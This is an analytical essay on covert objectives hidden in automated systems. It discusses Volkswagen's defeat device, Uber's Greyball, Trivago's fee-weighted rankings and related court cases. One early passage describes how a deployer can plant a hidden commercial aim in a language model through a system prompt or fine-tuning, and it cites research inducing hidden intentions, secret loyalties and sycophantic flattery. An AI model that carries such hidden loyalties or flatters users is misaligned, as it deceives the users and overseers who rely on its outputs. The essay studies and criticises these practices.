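# Hidden objectives in automated systems, and whether they defeat the firms and states that impose them

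## What a covert objective is, and what it would mean for one to be stable

Firms and governments now leave many decisions to automated systems, and they don't always tell the people affected what those systems are for. In 2015, for example, the American broker Charles Schwab launched a robo-adviser, a program that picks and rebalances a customer's investments without a human adviser. Schwab told customers that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined how much of their money sat in cash, and that the program would seek "optimal" returns. But according to *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), published by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Schwab's own data showed that under most market conditions the cash would leave customers with less money for the same amount of risk. Schwab moved the cash to its affiliated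 bank, lent it out, and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid. The SEC's head of enforcement, Gurbir Grewal, said of the cash share that "it was decided by how much money the company wanted to make". Three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million to settle the charges, without admitting or denying the findings.

The *deployer* is the firm or state that puts an automated system into use and decides what it should pursue. The *stated objective* is what the deployer tells users, customers or regulators the system is for. A *covert objective* is a further aim that the deployer gives the system and hides from people who would act differently if they knew about it.

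That definition has four parts: a deployer, an aim given to the system, an audience kept unaware of that aim, and a difference that knowing about it would make to them. The aim has to be in the system itself, so a salesman who lies about a machine with no hidden aim doesn't qualify. The audience doesn't have to be the customer. Volkswagen deceived regulators as well as drivers with diesel software that cleaned up the exhaust properly only during official tests.

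Most disputes are about what difference knowledge would make, and the law on deception already has a version of this test. The US Federal Trade Commission treats an omission as deceptive only if it is "material", meaning likely to affect what a consumer does or decides about a product. Similarly, under the European Union's rules on unfair commercial practices, a trader misleads by omission if the average consumer needed the missing information and, without it, is likely to make a transaction he would not have made otherwise. Both tests concern consumers, but for a regulator or a foreign government, the decision might be whether to approve a product or allow it into the country.

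### Where an aim can sit

The simplest way to give a program a covert objective is to write it into the code as an if-then rule. An early example reached Nevada's gaming regulators in 1989 and involved slot machines made by Universal, a Japanese-owned firm. The Los Angeles Times article *Misleading Slot Machines Retrofitted, Nevada Says* reported testimony that a computer inside the machines put jackpot symbols on the pay line, the row that decides whether a player has won, much more often than random selection would have. Players kept seeing near-misses, though the machines paid out no more often than others. Ed Allen, of the regulators' technical staff, explained that a patient player can work out the odds on an ordinary machine by counting the winning symbols over many pulls, but that this count was worthless on Universal's machines. The commission voted 4 to 1 to make Universal alter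 the machines, which made up nearly 10% of the state's 122,000. Universal's lawyer objected that competitors did the same thing just above and below the pay line.

A rule can be much more specific than that, if a contested allegation from Poland is right. 404 Media's *Polish Hackers Repaired Trains the Manufacturer Artificially Bricked* reports that the manufacturer Newag put code in its trains that stopped them from running once a GPS tracker showed they had spent a certain number of days at an independent repair company's workshop. Newag denies this and, according to Railway Technology, blames a negative marketing campaign by its competitors.

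Many systems work differently. They score every available option and pick the best, and a covert objective can then sit in the score, as a weight on something that the audience doesn't know about. Take an imaginary navigation app that promises drivers the fastest route. A restaurant pays the app's owner 20 cents for every car that the app sends past its door. For each route, the app computes

cost = T − w × P

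where T is the travel time in minutes, P is the restaurant's payment in dollars, and w says how many minutes of the driver's time the owner will trade for a dollar. The app recommends the route with the lowest cost. If w is 0, that is the fastest route. If w is 10, the restaurant's payment is worth two minutes, and the road past the restaurant wins whenever it is less than two minutes slower than the best alternative. On most trips the restaurant is nowhere near and the weight changes nothing. On the others, a detour of a minute or so has any number of innocent explanations.

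A deployer can also put a covert objective in a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. Language models generate text from patterns learned from very large amounts of writing, and a deployer can steer them in ordinary language. A *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that the deployer gives the model before the user writes anything, and that the user normally doesn't see. One sentence in it ("when users mention back pain, speak well of this brand of mattress") is enough to create a covert objective. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on chosen examples to change its behaviour. A deployer could fine-tune a model on thousands of conversations in which the assistant praises the mattress. The preference would then be spread across the model's numerical parameters, with no sentence that states it.

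None of this takes much skill. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) induced ten kinds of what they call hidden intentions, including commercial and political manipulation, in two small, freely available models. They used role instructions and a routing step, with no retraining, to make the behaviour appear only when a question touched a chosen topic. They also cite press reports that the makers of some mental-health apps had prompted the apps to promote drug sales without telling users that this was advertising.

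### What falls outside

Whether secrecy about an automated system involves a covert objective depends on whether the concealed part would change anyone's decision. Plenty of secrecy does not. An ordinary trade secret conceals how a system reaches its aim. For example, a search engine may hide its ranking formula from spammers, but searchers who learned the formula would have no reason to leave. A firm can also apply the term "trade secret" to a ranking weight that someone paid for, so the term alone doesn't rule out a covert objective.

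The same goes for system prompts. Suppose a bank's chatbot has confidential instructions to be polite, keep its answers short and pass mortgage questions to a human. A customer who read them wouldn't mind. But the customer would object if the instructions also told the chatbot never to mention that customers can cancel a fee.

Openly declared bias, however strong, is also not a covert objective. If a supermarket discloses that its app favors the supermarket's own brands, shoppers can discount the app's recommendations. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* makes the same distinction for AI models. It defines a secret loyalty as a model's tendency to advance a particular actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. If the developer documents the loyalty in the model's specification, it is overt, and the paper argues that market pressure and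 public scrutiny can at least have some effect on it.

A bug may also favour one party for years by accident, and a language model can pick up goals in training that nobody intended. One common training method rewards a model for answers that human raters like, and raters tend to like agreement. Srivastav and colleagues give the example of a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users to the point of endorsing plainly harmful ideas. They count such behaviour as a hidden intention whether or not anyone planned it. This definition suits their purpose of detection, since the user suffers the same either way, but it is less suited to asking whether concealment defeats whoever imposes it, because nobody imposes an accident.

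A bug becomes a covert objective once a firm discovers that it earns money and decides to leave it in and say nothing. The same would be true of flattery by a model if its developer noticed it, saw that flattered customers stayed longer, and quietly kept it.

### The restaurant on the route

The navigation app easily meets the definition. Its owner is the deployer, the weight w is the aim, and the drivers are the audience that doesn't know about it. At least some of them would switch to another app if they knew. Small changes to the example make it harder to classify.

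Whether an objective is covert always depends on the audience. If the owner discloses the arrangement on page 40 of the terms of use, almost no driver will read it, so the objective is still covert to drivers. US regulators took this view of the retailer Sears in 2009. Sears had put a program on people's computers and told them that it would follow their "online browsing". According to the FTC's complaint, the program also collected online bank statements, drug prescription records and the contents of shopping carts, and Sears fully disclosed this only in a long licence agreement that people reached after several registration steps. The notice was in the 75th line of the terms, according to Research Live's *Sears to destroy web tracking data*. The settlement required any future disclosure of this kind to come before installation and outside the licence agreement. A journalist or a rival's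 lawyer can still read page 40 at any time, however, so the owner has not concealed the payments from everyone.

Now suppose the owner announces prominently that "partners may influence some routes" but doesn't say how much time this adds. Whether the objective is still partly covert depends on the delay, since most drivers would mind losing ten minutes but not ten seconds. If the true delay would drive people away, the weight given to partners is still a covert part of the objective, even though their influence has been disclosed.

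The Schwab case was partly about this. Charles Schwab's *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC Related to 2015-2018 Disclosures* says that customers could choose to pay no advisory fee in return for letting the company hold some of their money in cash, and that the company does not hide that it earns revenue for its services. The SEC's complaint was about what the arrangement cost the customer. The disclosure attached to Schwab's statement does say that the cash lowers performance "under certain market conditions", but the SEC's phrase for the earlier period was "most market conditions". A customer could reasonably choose differently depending on whether "certain" or "most" is right.

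In a last variant, the terms don't mention the weight, and most of the app's own staff don't know about it either. Two executives and one engineer arranged it. This is still a covert objective, since the people with authority over the system chose it, and it is now hidden from most of the staff as well as the drivers. Some of those staff might act differently if they knew, for example by resigning or calling a newspaper. But if the engineer had acted alone and pocketed the restaurant's money, the app's owner would be a victim of the hidden objective, not its deployer.

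### Three meanings of "stable"

People who say that a covert objective can't last may mean that it won't stay secret, that it will stop benefiting the deployer, or that somebody who knows about it has a reason to reveal it. In the last case, the objective stays secret only as long as that person doesn't act.

An objective's secrecy and its benefit to its owner can end at different times. Schwab's cash allocation still earns money, though it is no longer secret. Charles Schwab's *Schwab Intelligent Portfolios Sweep Program*, a customer page with rates for June 2026, describes the cash programme as a required feature of the robo-adviser and states that Schwab's bank earns income on it. The objective is now a disclosed term of business, so it is no longer covert. In the restaurant example, if the restaurant goes bankrupt and nobody resets w, the app's objective stays secret but earns its owner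 nothing, while still delaying drivers by two minutes.

Economists would call a secret an equilibrium if nobody who holds it could do better by revealing it, given what everyone else is doing. A secret that is safe in this sense can still leak by accident, through a lost laptop or a curious academic. An unsafe one can last for years because the engineer who would gain from talking is timid or hasn't heard that whistleblowers can collect rewards. Competitors often make a secret unstable, because they can take a machine apart and profit from what they find. At the Nevada hearing, the lawyer for International Game Technology, a leading rival of Universal, argued that Universal's near-misses went far beyond those of other machines. Universal's side complained that the affair served its rival's interests, which may have been true.

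### The argument that concealment defeats itself

The claim that covert objectives defeat the deployers who impose them has four premises.

1. Exposure is likely. *Exposure* is the point at which the people deceived, or someone able to punish the deployer, learn of the covert objective.
2. Exposure costs the deployer more than concealment gained.
3. The people who decide on concealment bear that cost.
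4. Independently of the rest, the hidden aim damages the system, or the deployer's control of it, even while the secret holds.

A deployer should expect to lose by concealing an objective if exposure is likely and the resulting losses would exceed the gains from concealment. That expectation alone wouldn't stop anyone, because a firm could lose this way repeatedly while its managers acted in their own interest, collecting their bonuses and moving on. So the argument also requires the losses to fall on the people who make the decision. Damage done while the objective is still secret would be a reason against concealment even if the truth never came out.

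Showing that exposure is likely requires an estimate of the *exposure rate*, the chance that a covert objective that is still secret will come to light in a given year. At 5% a year, about 60% of covert objectives would still be secret after ten years, and at 20% only about 11% would. Estimating the rate requires some idea of how many covert objectives exist, including those nobody has found, but the known cases are only the ones that came out. It also matters how long the deployer needs to keep the objective secret; the conduct that the SEC described at Schwab lasted less than four years.

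Whether concealment is profitable also depends on the exposure rate. Suppose concealment brings in g dollars a year and the yearly exposure rate is h. Ignoring interest, the deployer collects g/h on average before exposure, so concealment loses money on average only if the loss at exposure is larger than g/h. At an exposure rate of 5%, that is twenty years' worth of gains. The loss includes fines, damages, the cost of repairs and any *reputational loss*, the further fall in a firm's value because others now trade with it on worse terms.

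The gain is harder to measure, because it is only what the deployer earned from concealment beyond what it would have earned by being open. Of Schwab's $187 million, about $52 million was interest and disgorgement, which is the repayment of gains from a violation, and $135 million was a penalty. If the $52 million is taken as the gain, Schwab paid about 3.6 times what it gained. But Schwab still earns income on the cash with the disclosure in place, so some of that revenue may never have depended on secrecy. The $52 million may also leave out the value of customers who came because Schwab advertised that it had no hidden fees.

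Finding out whether the people who approved a covert objective are penalized for it would require a record of who they were, what they earned from it, whether they were still in their posts when it came out, and whether they then lost pay, lost their jobs or were jailed. The SEC's announcement lists three Schwab companies as the parties charged and no individuals, and Schwab booked a $200 million charge against its own results. For a state, the equivalent record would cover ministers and officials, who may have left office long before anyone finds out.

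To show that a hidden objective harms its deployer while it is still secret, the evidence has to come from before exposure, and ideally from a comparison with the same system without the hidden aim. The lower returns that the SEC described don't qualify, because they fell on Schwab's customers, while Schwab earned income from the cash. In the navigation app, engineers who don't know about w might notice drivers ignoring the recommended road, conclude that the traffic forecasts must be wrong, and "correct" accurate forecasts. Or an outsider might discover that the app will send cars past any address with a payment attached, and start adding addresses. In either case the owner would be worse off even if no driver had learned about the restaurant.

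## Systems that behave differently when inspected

Some systems pursue their stated objective only during inspections, and otherwise pursue one that the deployer conceals from the inspector. The program follows a rule for switching between the two, so the deployer needs a reliable sign that an inspection is under way.

Official tests are often easy for a system to recognise, because testers want results that they can reproduce. Until 2017 the European Union tested new types of car on the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), a laboratory run of about 20 minutes and 11 kilometres on rollers. Every car started within the same range of temperatures and followed the same published speeds, second by second. Ordinary driving doesn't follow that schedule, so a program that compares the car's progress with it will rarely misidentify a test.

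A program that tries to detect tests can make two kinds of mistake, and one is much worse for the deployer. If the program misses a test, the car may fail and the regulator will start asking questions. If it mistakes ordinary driving for a test, the car runs cleanly on the road for a while. A careful deployer will therefore start the car in test mode and switch out of it only when the driving has clearly departed from the test schedule. Volkswagen did this, and the approach caused trouble for its own engineers years before any outsider discovered it.

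### Volkswagen's diesel engines

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that damage health and help form smog. In *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and others*, the English judge Cockerill (2026) described three ways to reduce them, each with drawbacks for the driver. The engine can feed some of its exhaust back into the cylinders, which lowers the combustion temperature and so the NOx, but uses more fuel and makes more soot. A "lean NOx trap" stores the gas, but the engine has to burn extra fuel several times an hour to empty it. Selective catalytic reduction sprays a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, into the hot exhaust. It can remove more than 90% of the NOx, but the car needs a tank for the fluid, and manufacturers didn't want customers to have to refill it between services.

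In 2006 Volkswagen was developing a diesel engine for the United States, where the NOx limit was 0.07 grams per mile, about a quarter of what Europe's next standard would allow. According to the statement of facts that Volkswagen accepted when it pleaded guilty in 2017, supervisors realised they could not design an engine that would both meet the American limit and attract enough customers, so they had engineers write software to recognise the emissions test.

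In its notice of violation, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) listed the software's inputs as steering wheel position, car speed, how long the engine had been running, and air pressure. Moritz Contag and colleagues, a group of computer scientists, took the engine software apart in 2017 and found that it tracked the distance driven against the time since the engine started. The emission controls worked fully while the car stayed inside a narrow band around a known test schedule. Once the car left the band, the software switched to a road setting with much higher emissions. Cockerill, drawing on an earlier case, recounts that the European version opened the exhaust recirculation valve wider when it detected the approval test.

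By 2012, parts of the exhaust system were failing in some cars in the United States. Engineers suspected that the cautious switching rule was keeping the cars in test mode on the road, which put more stress on the hardware than it was built to take. According to the statement of facts, they reported this to their supervisors, who encouraged them to keep concealing the software and told them to destroy the document that explained it. The engineers then added the steering-wheel check, because the wheel stays almost straight throughout a test on rollers but soon turns on the road.

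This is evidence for the fourth premise, that a hidden aim damages the system even while it remains secret. The covert objective broke parts, and only people who knew about the software could diagnose the fault. But the damage was modest, and the engineers had a remedy, which made the concealment more elaborate. Nobody in charge seems to have treated the damage as a reason to stop.

The people who exposed Volkswagen's secret were not looking for it. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, paid a team at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars' emissions on American roads, partly in the hope of showing Europeans that diesels could be clean. In 2013 the team put portable analysers in three cars. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for NOx, depending on the route, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third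 car, a BMW X5, mostly stayed within the limit, so the road couldn't explain the Volkswagens' results. California's air regulator then gave the two Volkswagens the official test in its laboratory, and both passed.

For more than a year Volkswagen gave the regulators technical excuses. In December 2014 it recalled about 500,000 American cars for a software update that was supposed to solve the problem. California tested repaired cars in the spring of 2015 and found that they still emitted far too much on the road. The regulators then told Volkswagen they would not approve its 2016 models without an explanation, and on 3 September 2015 the company admitted the cars contained a defeat device. The EPA made this public on 18 September.

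Volkswagen kept the secret through about seven years of American sales. A regulator that relied on its own official test could have missed it indefinitely. The road test was cheap, but somebody had to think of doing it. Even then, the regulators got an admission only because Volkswagen needed their approval each year for the next year's cars.

#### What it cost, and whom

Volkswagen admitted putting the software in 11 million diesel vehicles worldwide. It has since paid more than €32 billion in fines and compensation, mainly in the United States, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*. That is about €2,900 per car. To break even, Volkswagen would have had to earn that much more per car through concealment than with an honest design, and it is hard to see how it could have.

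The cost per car differed greatly between countries, however. Only about 590,000 of the cars were in the United States. Even if only half of the money went there, Volkswagen paid about €27,000 per American car, more than many of them cost new. It paid at most about €1,500 for each of the other ten million or so. If Volkswagen had sold the same cars only in Europe, the second premise, that exposure costs more than concealment gained, would look much less secure.

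American courts sent two Volkswagen employees to prison in 2017. James Liang, an engineer, received 40 months, and Oliver Schmidt, a manager who had dealt with American regulators, received seven years. In Germany, Rupert Stadler, the former head of Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi, received a suspended sentence and a fine in 2023. In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig convicted four more former managers and engineers of fraud. It sentenced the former head of diesel development to four and a half years in prison and a former head of drive electronics to two years and seven months, and gave the other two suspended sentences. Martin Winterkorn, chief executive until September 2015, denies the charges against him. His trial began in 2024, but the court soon halted it because of his health.

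The record is mixed on the third premise, that the people who decide on concealment suffer the consequences. Several of those responsible went to prison, which did not happen in the Schwab case. But the German convictions of 2025 came almost nineteen years after the original decision. In the meantime shareholders, many of whom had bought in long after 2006, paid nearly all of the €32 billion. The prospect of prison nineteen years later, with a chance of never being caught, probably would not have deterred a manager much in 2006.

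The software also failed commercially. Volkswagen wanted to sell 800,000 cars a year under its own brand in the United States by 2018, and "clean diesel" was central to its pitch. In 2016 its head of North America said the company no longer expected to offer new diesels there, and in 2018 the brand sold about 354,000 cars in the country. Volkswagen might have missed the target anyway, since most Americans had never shown much interest in diesel cars, but it also lost the product line that the deception was meant to make possible.

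Volkswagen's worldwide sales recovered quickly. The group delivered 10.1 million vehicles in 2014, 9.9 million in 2015, and 10.3 million in 2016, when it overtook Toyota as the world's largest carmaker. In 2019 it delivered almost 11 million. These figures don't measure profit, and nobody knows how many cars Volkswagen would have sold without the scandal. But customers did not abandon the company despite the scale of its deception, and regulators and courts hurt it far more than car buyers did.

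Later cases suggest that even this example had a limited effect on others. In 2024 the engine maker Cummins agreed to a $1.675 billion penalty, without admitting wrongdoing, over alleged defeat devices in Ram pickup trucks from model years 2013 to 2019. In 2025 Toyota's truck subsidiary Hino pleaded guilty in a $1.6 billion case over false emissions data for engines sold from 2010 to 2022. In both cases, sales continued for years after Volkswagen's admission.

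### What counts as a defeat device

Volkswagen's software is an easy case to judge. Most emission controls also change their behaviour with temperature, speed or altitude, often for good reasons, and they may happen to work best under test conditions. Distinguishing a dishonest design from an ordinary compromise therefore requires a definition.

The EU's emissions regulation of 2007 defines a defeat device as a design element that senses temperature, speed or some other parameter "for the purpose of" changing how the emission controls operate, and that reduces their effectiveness in conditions "which may reasonably be expected" in normal use. The regulation bans such devices, with a few exceptions, such as when the engine needs protection from damage. The idea came from the United States, where, as Cockerill notes, six truck manufacturers had used software in the early 1990s to recognise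 the test cycle and adjust their emissions.

About 1.6 million owners of diesel cars relied on this definition when they sued Mercedes, Ford, Renault, Nissan, Peugeot-Citroën and other manufacturers in the largest group action that English courts have heard. The cars dated from roughly 2012 to 2018, and the court examined 20 sample cars and about 40 alleged devices. Nobody claimed that any of the cars contained Volkswagen's software, and only about seven of the devices were alleged to recognise the test. The others made the emissions controls work well in the test and less well elsewhere. According to the summary of the High Court's judgment, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), both sides agreed that the legal limits on emissions applied only in the test.

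The owners argued that the controls should work on the road more or less as they did in the test, at any temperature from −15°C to 40°C. Cockerill pointed out that this would make a car illegal if it recirculated a fraction of a percentage point less exhaust for a moment or two at −10°C. Practically every diesel car of the period would fail that standard. Some manufacturers took the opposite position, almost as extreme, and asked the court to weigh NOx against carbon dioxide, soot, fuel use and safety, and to leave the balance to their engineers. Cockerill rejected this because nobody could enforce it. Volkswagen had already made a version of this argument in an English court in 2020 and lost.

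She concluded on 10 July 2026 that a defeat device senses the test or its boundaries and is meant to make the emission controls work better there than on the road. She relied partly on the definition's wording. It requires an element to sense something "for the purpose of" changing the controls, which she took to mean that somebody must have intended this, and she thought the definition made sense only as a comparison between the test and everything else. She also relied on the practical difficulty of applying the owners' reading. To prove that a calibration reduced effectiveness in normal driving, their lawyers needed road tests, software engineers and climate experts, and the court still had no satisfactory way to isolate the effect of one setting.

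Mercedes's lawyers argued that only a device that recognises the test cycle itself should count. Cockerill did not go that far, because she thought this would invite manufacturers to cheat by recognising "the foothills of the test", with settings slightly wider than the test conditions. She called these boundary devices. They can be identified because the setting changes close to the limits of the test, with no good engineering reason for it to change there.

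Her definition resembles the one used here for a covert objective, because both require that somebody chose the aim. A control that simply works badly in cold weather meets neither definition. The two definitions differ on disclosure. The rules required manufacturers to tell the approval authority how exhaust recirculation worked at low temperatures. If a company described its system fully and the authority approved it, the company did not deceive the authority, even if the car polluted heavily in cold weather. But if the company left out that it had reduced recirculation to save fuel, and the authority would have refused approval had it known, the company had a covert objective, even if English law finds no defeat device.

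#### The devices that failed

Under this definition, the owners lost most of their case. The judge found unlawful devices in three of the 20 cars, one Mercedes and two from Peugeot-Citroën, according to the claimants' solicitors, Leigh Day (2026). In a later ruling in the same litigation, *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and others*, another judge, Constable (2026), summarises how the devices worked.

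The Mercedes device controlled the temperature of the engine coolant. Normally a wax thermostat keeps coolant away from the radiator until the engine is warm. The device overrode the thermostat under certain air and oil temperatures and pressures, and the official test met all of these conditions. The device also ran on a timer, which lasted slightly longer than the test at the temperatures the test allowed. Mercedes's expert had no credible explanation for this, and the company had few documents to offer.

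The Peugeot-Citroën device split each main injection of fuel in two. It switched on only when seven measurements had the right values at the same time, and those values matched the simulated motorway section of the test. A timer also limited it. When the experts drove the sample cars on the road, it ran for one second. Cockerill accepted that its main purpose was to reduce noise and soot, but held that it was a defeat device because it was set up to give its best results in the test. A device with an innocent function can therefore also have a covert one, which makes the intention much harder to prove than in Volkswagen's case.

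Cockerill accepted some kinds of preparation for a test. Ford, Renault and Nissan had programmed their NOx traps to empty themselves during the preliminary drive, so every car began the test with an empty trap. She saw this as a way to get repeatable results. Ford compared optimisation to a job application, in which candidates naturally present themselves as well as they can. She agreed up to a point, but thought it risky for a manufacturer to rely on this if its engineers had never checked whether the car would pass without the special setting.

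Cockerill also worked out what she would have decided if the owners had been right about the law. Constable records that the owners' lawyers understood those findings to mean that 12 of the 20 cars had unlawful devices. That is four times as many as under the definition she adopted, with the same software and test results. Any count of covert objectives in the car industry will therefore depend at least as much on the definition as on what the engineers did.

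#### The wider European reading

The EU Court of Justice had come much closer to the owners' position. In *CLCV*, a 2020 Volkswagen case, it held that a program that systematically improves emissions during the approval test is a defeat device. In *GSMB Invest* (2022), it considered Volkswagen software that fully recirculated exhaust only between 15°C and 33°C, a range engineers call a thermal window. In colder air the software reduced recirculation, stopping it entirely at −5°C. The court held that temperatures below 15°C are normal in Europe, so software that weakened emission controls at those temperatures was a defeat device, even without proof that it recognised a test.

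*CLCV*, decided just before the Brexit transition period ended, binds English courts, but *GSMB Invest* does not. Cockerill read the earlier decision as about test recognition and declined to follow the later one. In *GSMB Invest*, the national court had wrongly told the European judges that diesel cars had to pass an emissions test at −7°C. The parties had also conceded which temperatures and altitudes were normal, whereas the parties in London disputed this with four expert witnesses.

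These are serious criticisms, but they don't settle which reading is better. The European judges might well have reached the same result without the mistake about cold tests, since a 15°C limit excludes a good part of the year in much of Europe. The EU's newer 2024 regulation gives some support to each reading. It bans "manipulation devices", which make a car appear compliant in a test when it isn't compliant on the road, and Cockerill took the change of wording as support for her view. Yet its preamble calls for "a broad assessment and interpretation", in line with the European court's case law.

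The European court has continued to apply its rule to Volkswagen. In *Volkswagen Liable for Defeat Devices, Top EU Court Rules*, Van Campenhout reported an August 2025 decision about cars that received the device either in production or through a later software update. A buyer can therefore have a claim over software that the company installed after the sale. But the court also allowed national judges to cap compensation at 15% of the purchase price, and Volkswagen expected the decision to have little effect because few German cases were still open.

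For now, the same thermal window may be illegal under EU law but legal under English law. In its commentary *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation*, the law firm Clifford Chance expects a "meaningful divergence" between the two. The owners' lawyers want the Court of Appeal to prevent it. Cockerill refused them permission to appeal on 8 October 2026 (Claims Journal, *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers*, 2026), but they intend to ask the Court of Appeal for permission directly (Leigh Day, *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment*, 2026).

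#### What the manufacturers have paid in England

The court had planned a trial on damages for October 2026 with all five lead manufacturers. After the July judgment, the owners and most of the manufacturers asked to postpone it. Constable postponed it for every manufacturer except Mercedes, which wanted the claims against it resolved. Only three of the sample claimants still had a case against Mercedes. One had bought a car on finance and later sold it, one still owned theirs, and one had returned theirs at the end of a lease.

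The owners say their cars were worth far less when they acquired them than cars without such a device, and they also want at least £500 each for distress. The manufacturers answer that software updates fixed the cars and that the owners had the use of them anyway. Mercedes has told the court that it owes its customers nothing because they suffered no loss, according to Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*.

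Mercedes may be right about that. Leigh Day concedes that the judge was not persuaded that the coolant device made any practical difference to NOx emissions in the car she examined. Mercedes had removed the device in an update in December 2015, three months after Volkswagen's admission. The timing suggests that the scandal scared Mercedes into removing it, which is some evidence of deterrence to weigh against the Cummins and Hino cases, though Mercedes could have had other reasons for the update.

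So far, it looks as if most of the money in the English litigation may go to the manufacturers. Law360's *Carmakers Seek £120M In Interim Costs After Dieselgate Win* reports that they asked for more than £120 million in interim legal costs after the July judgment, and that the owners warned their insurance might not cover it. Volkswagen, by contrast, had settled earlier English claims in 2022, according to the Global Legal Post's *High Court finds largely for manufacturers in 'behemoth' diesel emissions litigation*.

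The trial also shows how much work it can take to prove a covert objective when the deployer contests it. The two sides had to restore the cars' original software and test them in the laboratory and on the road, and their experts wrote more than 10,000 pages of reports. This was necessary even though the Volkswagen case had shown what to look for a decade earlier, and the manufacturers' code and internal documents were available. A single road test can expose a switch as blatant as Volkswagen's. A deployer who pursues the same aim through a temperature range and a timer, with a plausible explanation about soot, has a much better chance of getting away with it, even after the other side has read the code.

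### Uber's Greyball and the Newag trains

Uber, the ride-hailing company, built a system that identified the inspectors themselves, whereas emissions software detects a test procedure. In March 2017 the *New York Times* reported that Uber had used this tool, called Greyball, for several years in cities where its service was illegal or where officials were trying to restrict it. Officials would order a car through the app, then fine the driver or impound the vehicle. Uber looked for signs that a user was one of these officials, such as repeatedly opening and closing the app near government offices, or using a credit card issued by a police credit union. The app then showed that person cars that didn't exist, or no cars at all.

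Uber's app worked as advertised for everyone except the officials it targeted with a tool called Greyball. Uber's covert objective was to keep the authorities from catching its drivers, and the officials would have acted differently if they had seen the same app as everyone else. Uber first defended Greyball as protection against people who violated its terms of service, including some who wanted to harm drivers. Within a week it said it would stop using the tool against regulators.

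Greyball was harder to discover by testing than Volkswagen's software. An inspector can expose a defeat device by measuring the car's emissions on the road, because the car doesn't react to who is driving. An official to whom Greyball showed no cars could not tell that the person next to him saw six, unless they compared phones. Current and former employees eventually told the newspaper about Greyball, which dozens of people at the company had known about.

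Six months later Transport for London refused to renew Uber's licence for four main reasons. One was the company's "approach to explaining the use of Greyball in London", and the others concerned how it reported serious crimes and checked its drivers' medical certificates and backgrounds. Uber said that it had never used the tool in Britain to avoid regulators, and Transport for London had not shown that anyone had used it against London's inspectors. Nobody can say how much Greyball contributed to the refusal. Uber kept operating while it appealed, and in June 2018 a magistrate gave it a 15-month licence.

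Uber's punishment was mild compared with Volkswagen's. Greyball somewhat damaged a regulator's trust in Uber in one of the company's most important cities, and helped to put its licence at risk for nine months. But it may also have helped Uber to keep operating in other cities until it was so popular that banning it became politically difficult. If so, Uber had already gained most of the benefit by the time the public heard about Greyball. Nobody has published the figures needed to compare the two effects.

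The Polish trains made by Newag are harder to classify. The repair company SPS won a contract to overhaul several of them for a regional railway, but after the work some would not start, although nothing seemed wrong with them. SPS hired three members of the hacking group Dragon Sector, who reported finding code that locked a train after too many days in a rival's workshop, and an undocumented combination of buttons in the driver's cab that would unlock it.

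Newag has suggested that others tampered with the software. It sued SPS and the three hackers for copyright infringement and unfair competition, and the cases were still before the Polish courts at the end of 2024. The hackers have given a detailed account and presented their analysis in public, but a court may have to decide who wrote the code.

If the allegation is true, the trains did roughly the opposite of Volkswagen's cars. They ran normally in service and failed when another company took them in for maintenance. The software detected a competitor's workshop, and its purpose was to make the competitor look incompetent and send the railway back to the manufacturer. That purpose would still be covert, because the railway would hardly have bought trains on those terms. But the lock would have a weakness that defeat devices lack, because it has to cause a visible breakdown to have any effect.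 Each breakdown gave a repair company, with a contract to lose and the trains in its own workshop, a reason to investigate.

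## Undisclosed weights in rankings and feeds

Unlike a defeat device, which works only if it can recognise a test, a hidden weight in a ranking can operate all the time, on both customers and inspectors, because a sorted list doesn't show why one item ranks above another.

Most rankings sort items by a score. The program measures several features of each item, multiplies each measurement by a weight, and adds up the results:

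score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The x's are features such as price or distance, and the w's set how much each feature counts. Suppose a website compares three offers for the same hotel room. An offer earns one point for every dollar its price is below $300, plus w points for every dollar the booking site pays the website when a customer clicks. Customers don't know about this second weight.

| Offer | Price | Fee per click | Score if w = 0 | Score if w = 2 | Score if w = 10 |
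|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $200 | $1 | 100 | 102 | 110 |
| B | $202 | $3 | 98 | 104 | 128 |
| C | $220 | $4 | 80 | 88 | 120 |

If the ranking gives fees no weight (w = 0), the cheapest offer, A, comes first. Once w passes 1, offer B overtakes A, and a customer who takes the top offer pays $2 more than A costs. When w is 10, A comes last, behind an offer that costs $20 more. Anyone who had a few thousand such lists and knew the fees could estimate w, but customers don't know the fees.

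### Trivago and the best price

The German company Trivago ran a hotel comparison site whose television advertisements in Australia promised people their ideal hotel "for the best price". For each hotel, the site showed one offer in large green type and a few others in smaller type beside it. About 93% of clicks went to the green offer.

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, the consumer regulator, took Trivago to court in 2018. The judge, Moshinsky (2020), explained in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V.* how Trivago chose the offer it showed in green. Its program calculated a "composite score" for each offer and chose the highest-scoring one. The main inputs were the room price and the fee per click that the booking site had bid. If the fee was below a minimum, the offer didn't appear.

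Each side hired a computer scientist to examine the program and a sample of its data. The two experts agreed that in 66.8% of listings Trivago highlighted an offer when a cheaper one was available. The price difference was usually small, but in about one listing in nine the highlighted offer cost over 10% more than the cheapest. In 95.9% of the cases where the highlighted offer was not the cheapest, its booking site was paying a higher fee than the site with the cheapest offer.

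The experts disagreed about how much the fee mattered. The ACCC's expert, Bajanov, trained a statistical model to predict which offer would win, and from it attributed 53% to 59% of the outcome to the fee and at most 1% to the price. Trivago's expert, Parkes, changed the prices and fees and observed what the formula then selected. He put the relative importance of price at 46% to 60% and that of the fee at 34% to 45%.

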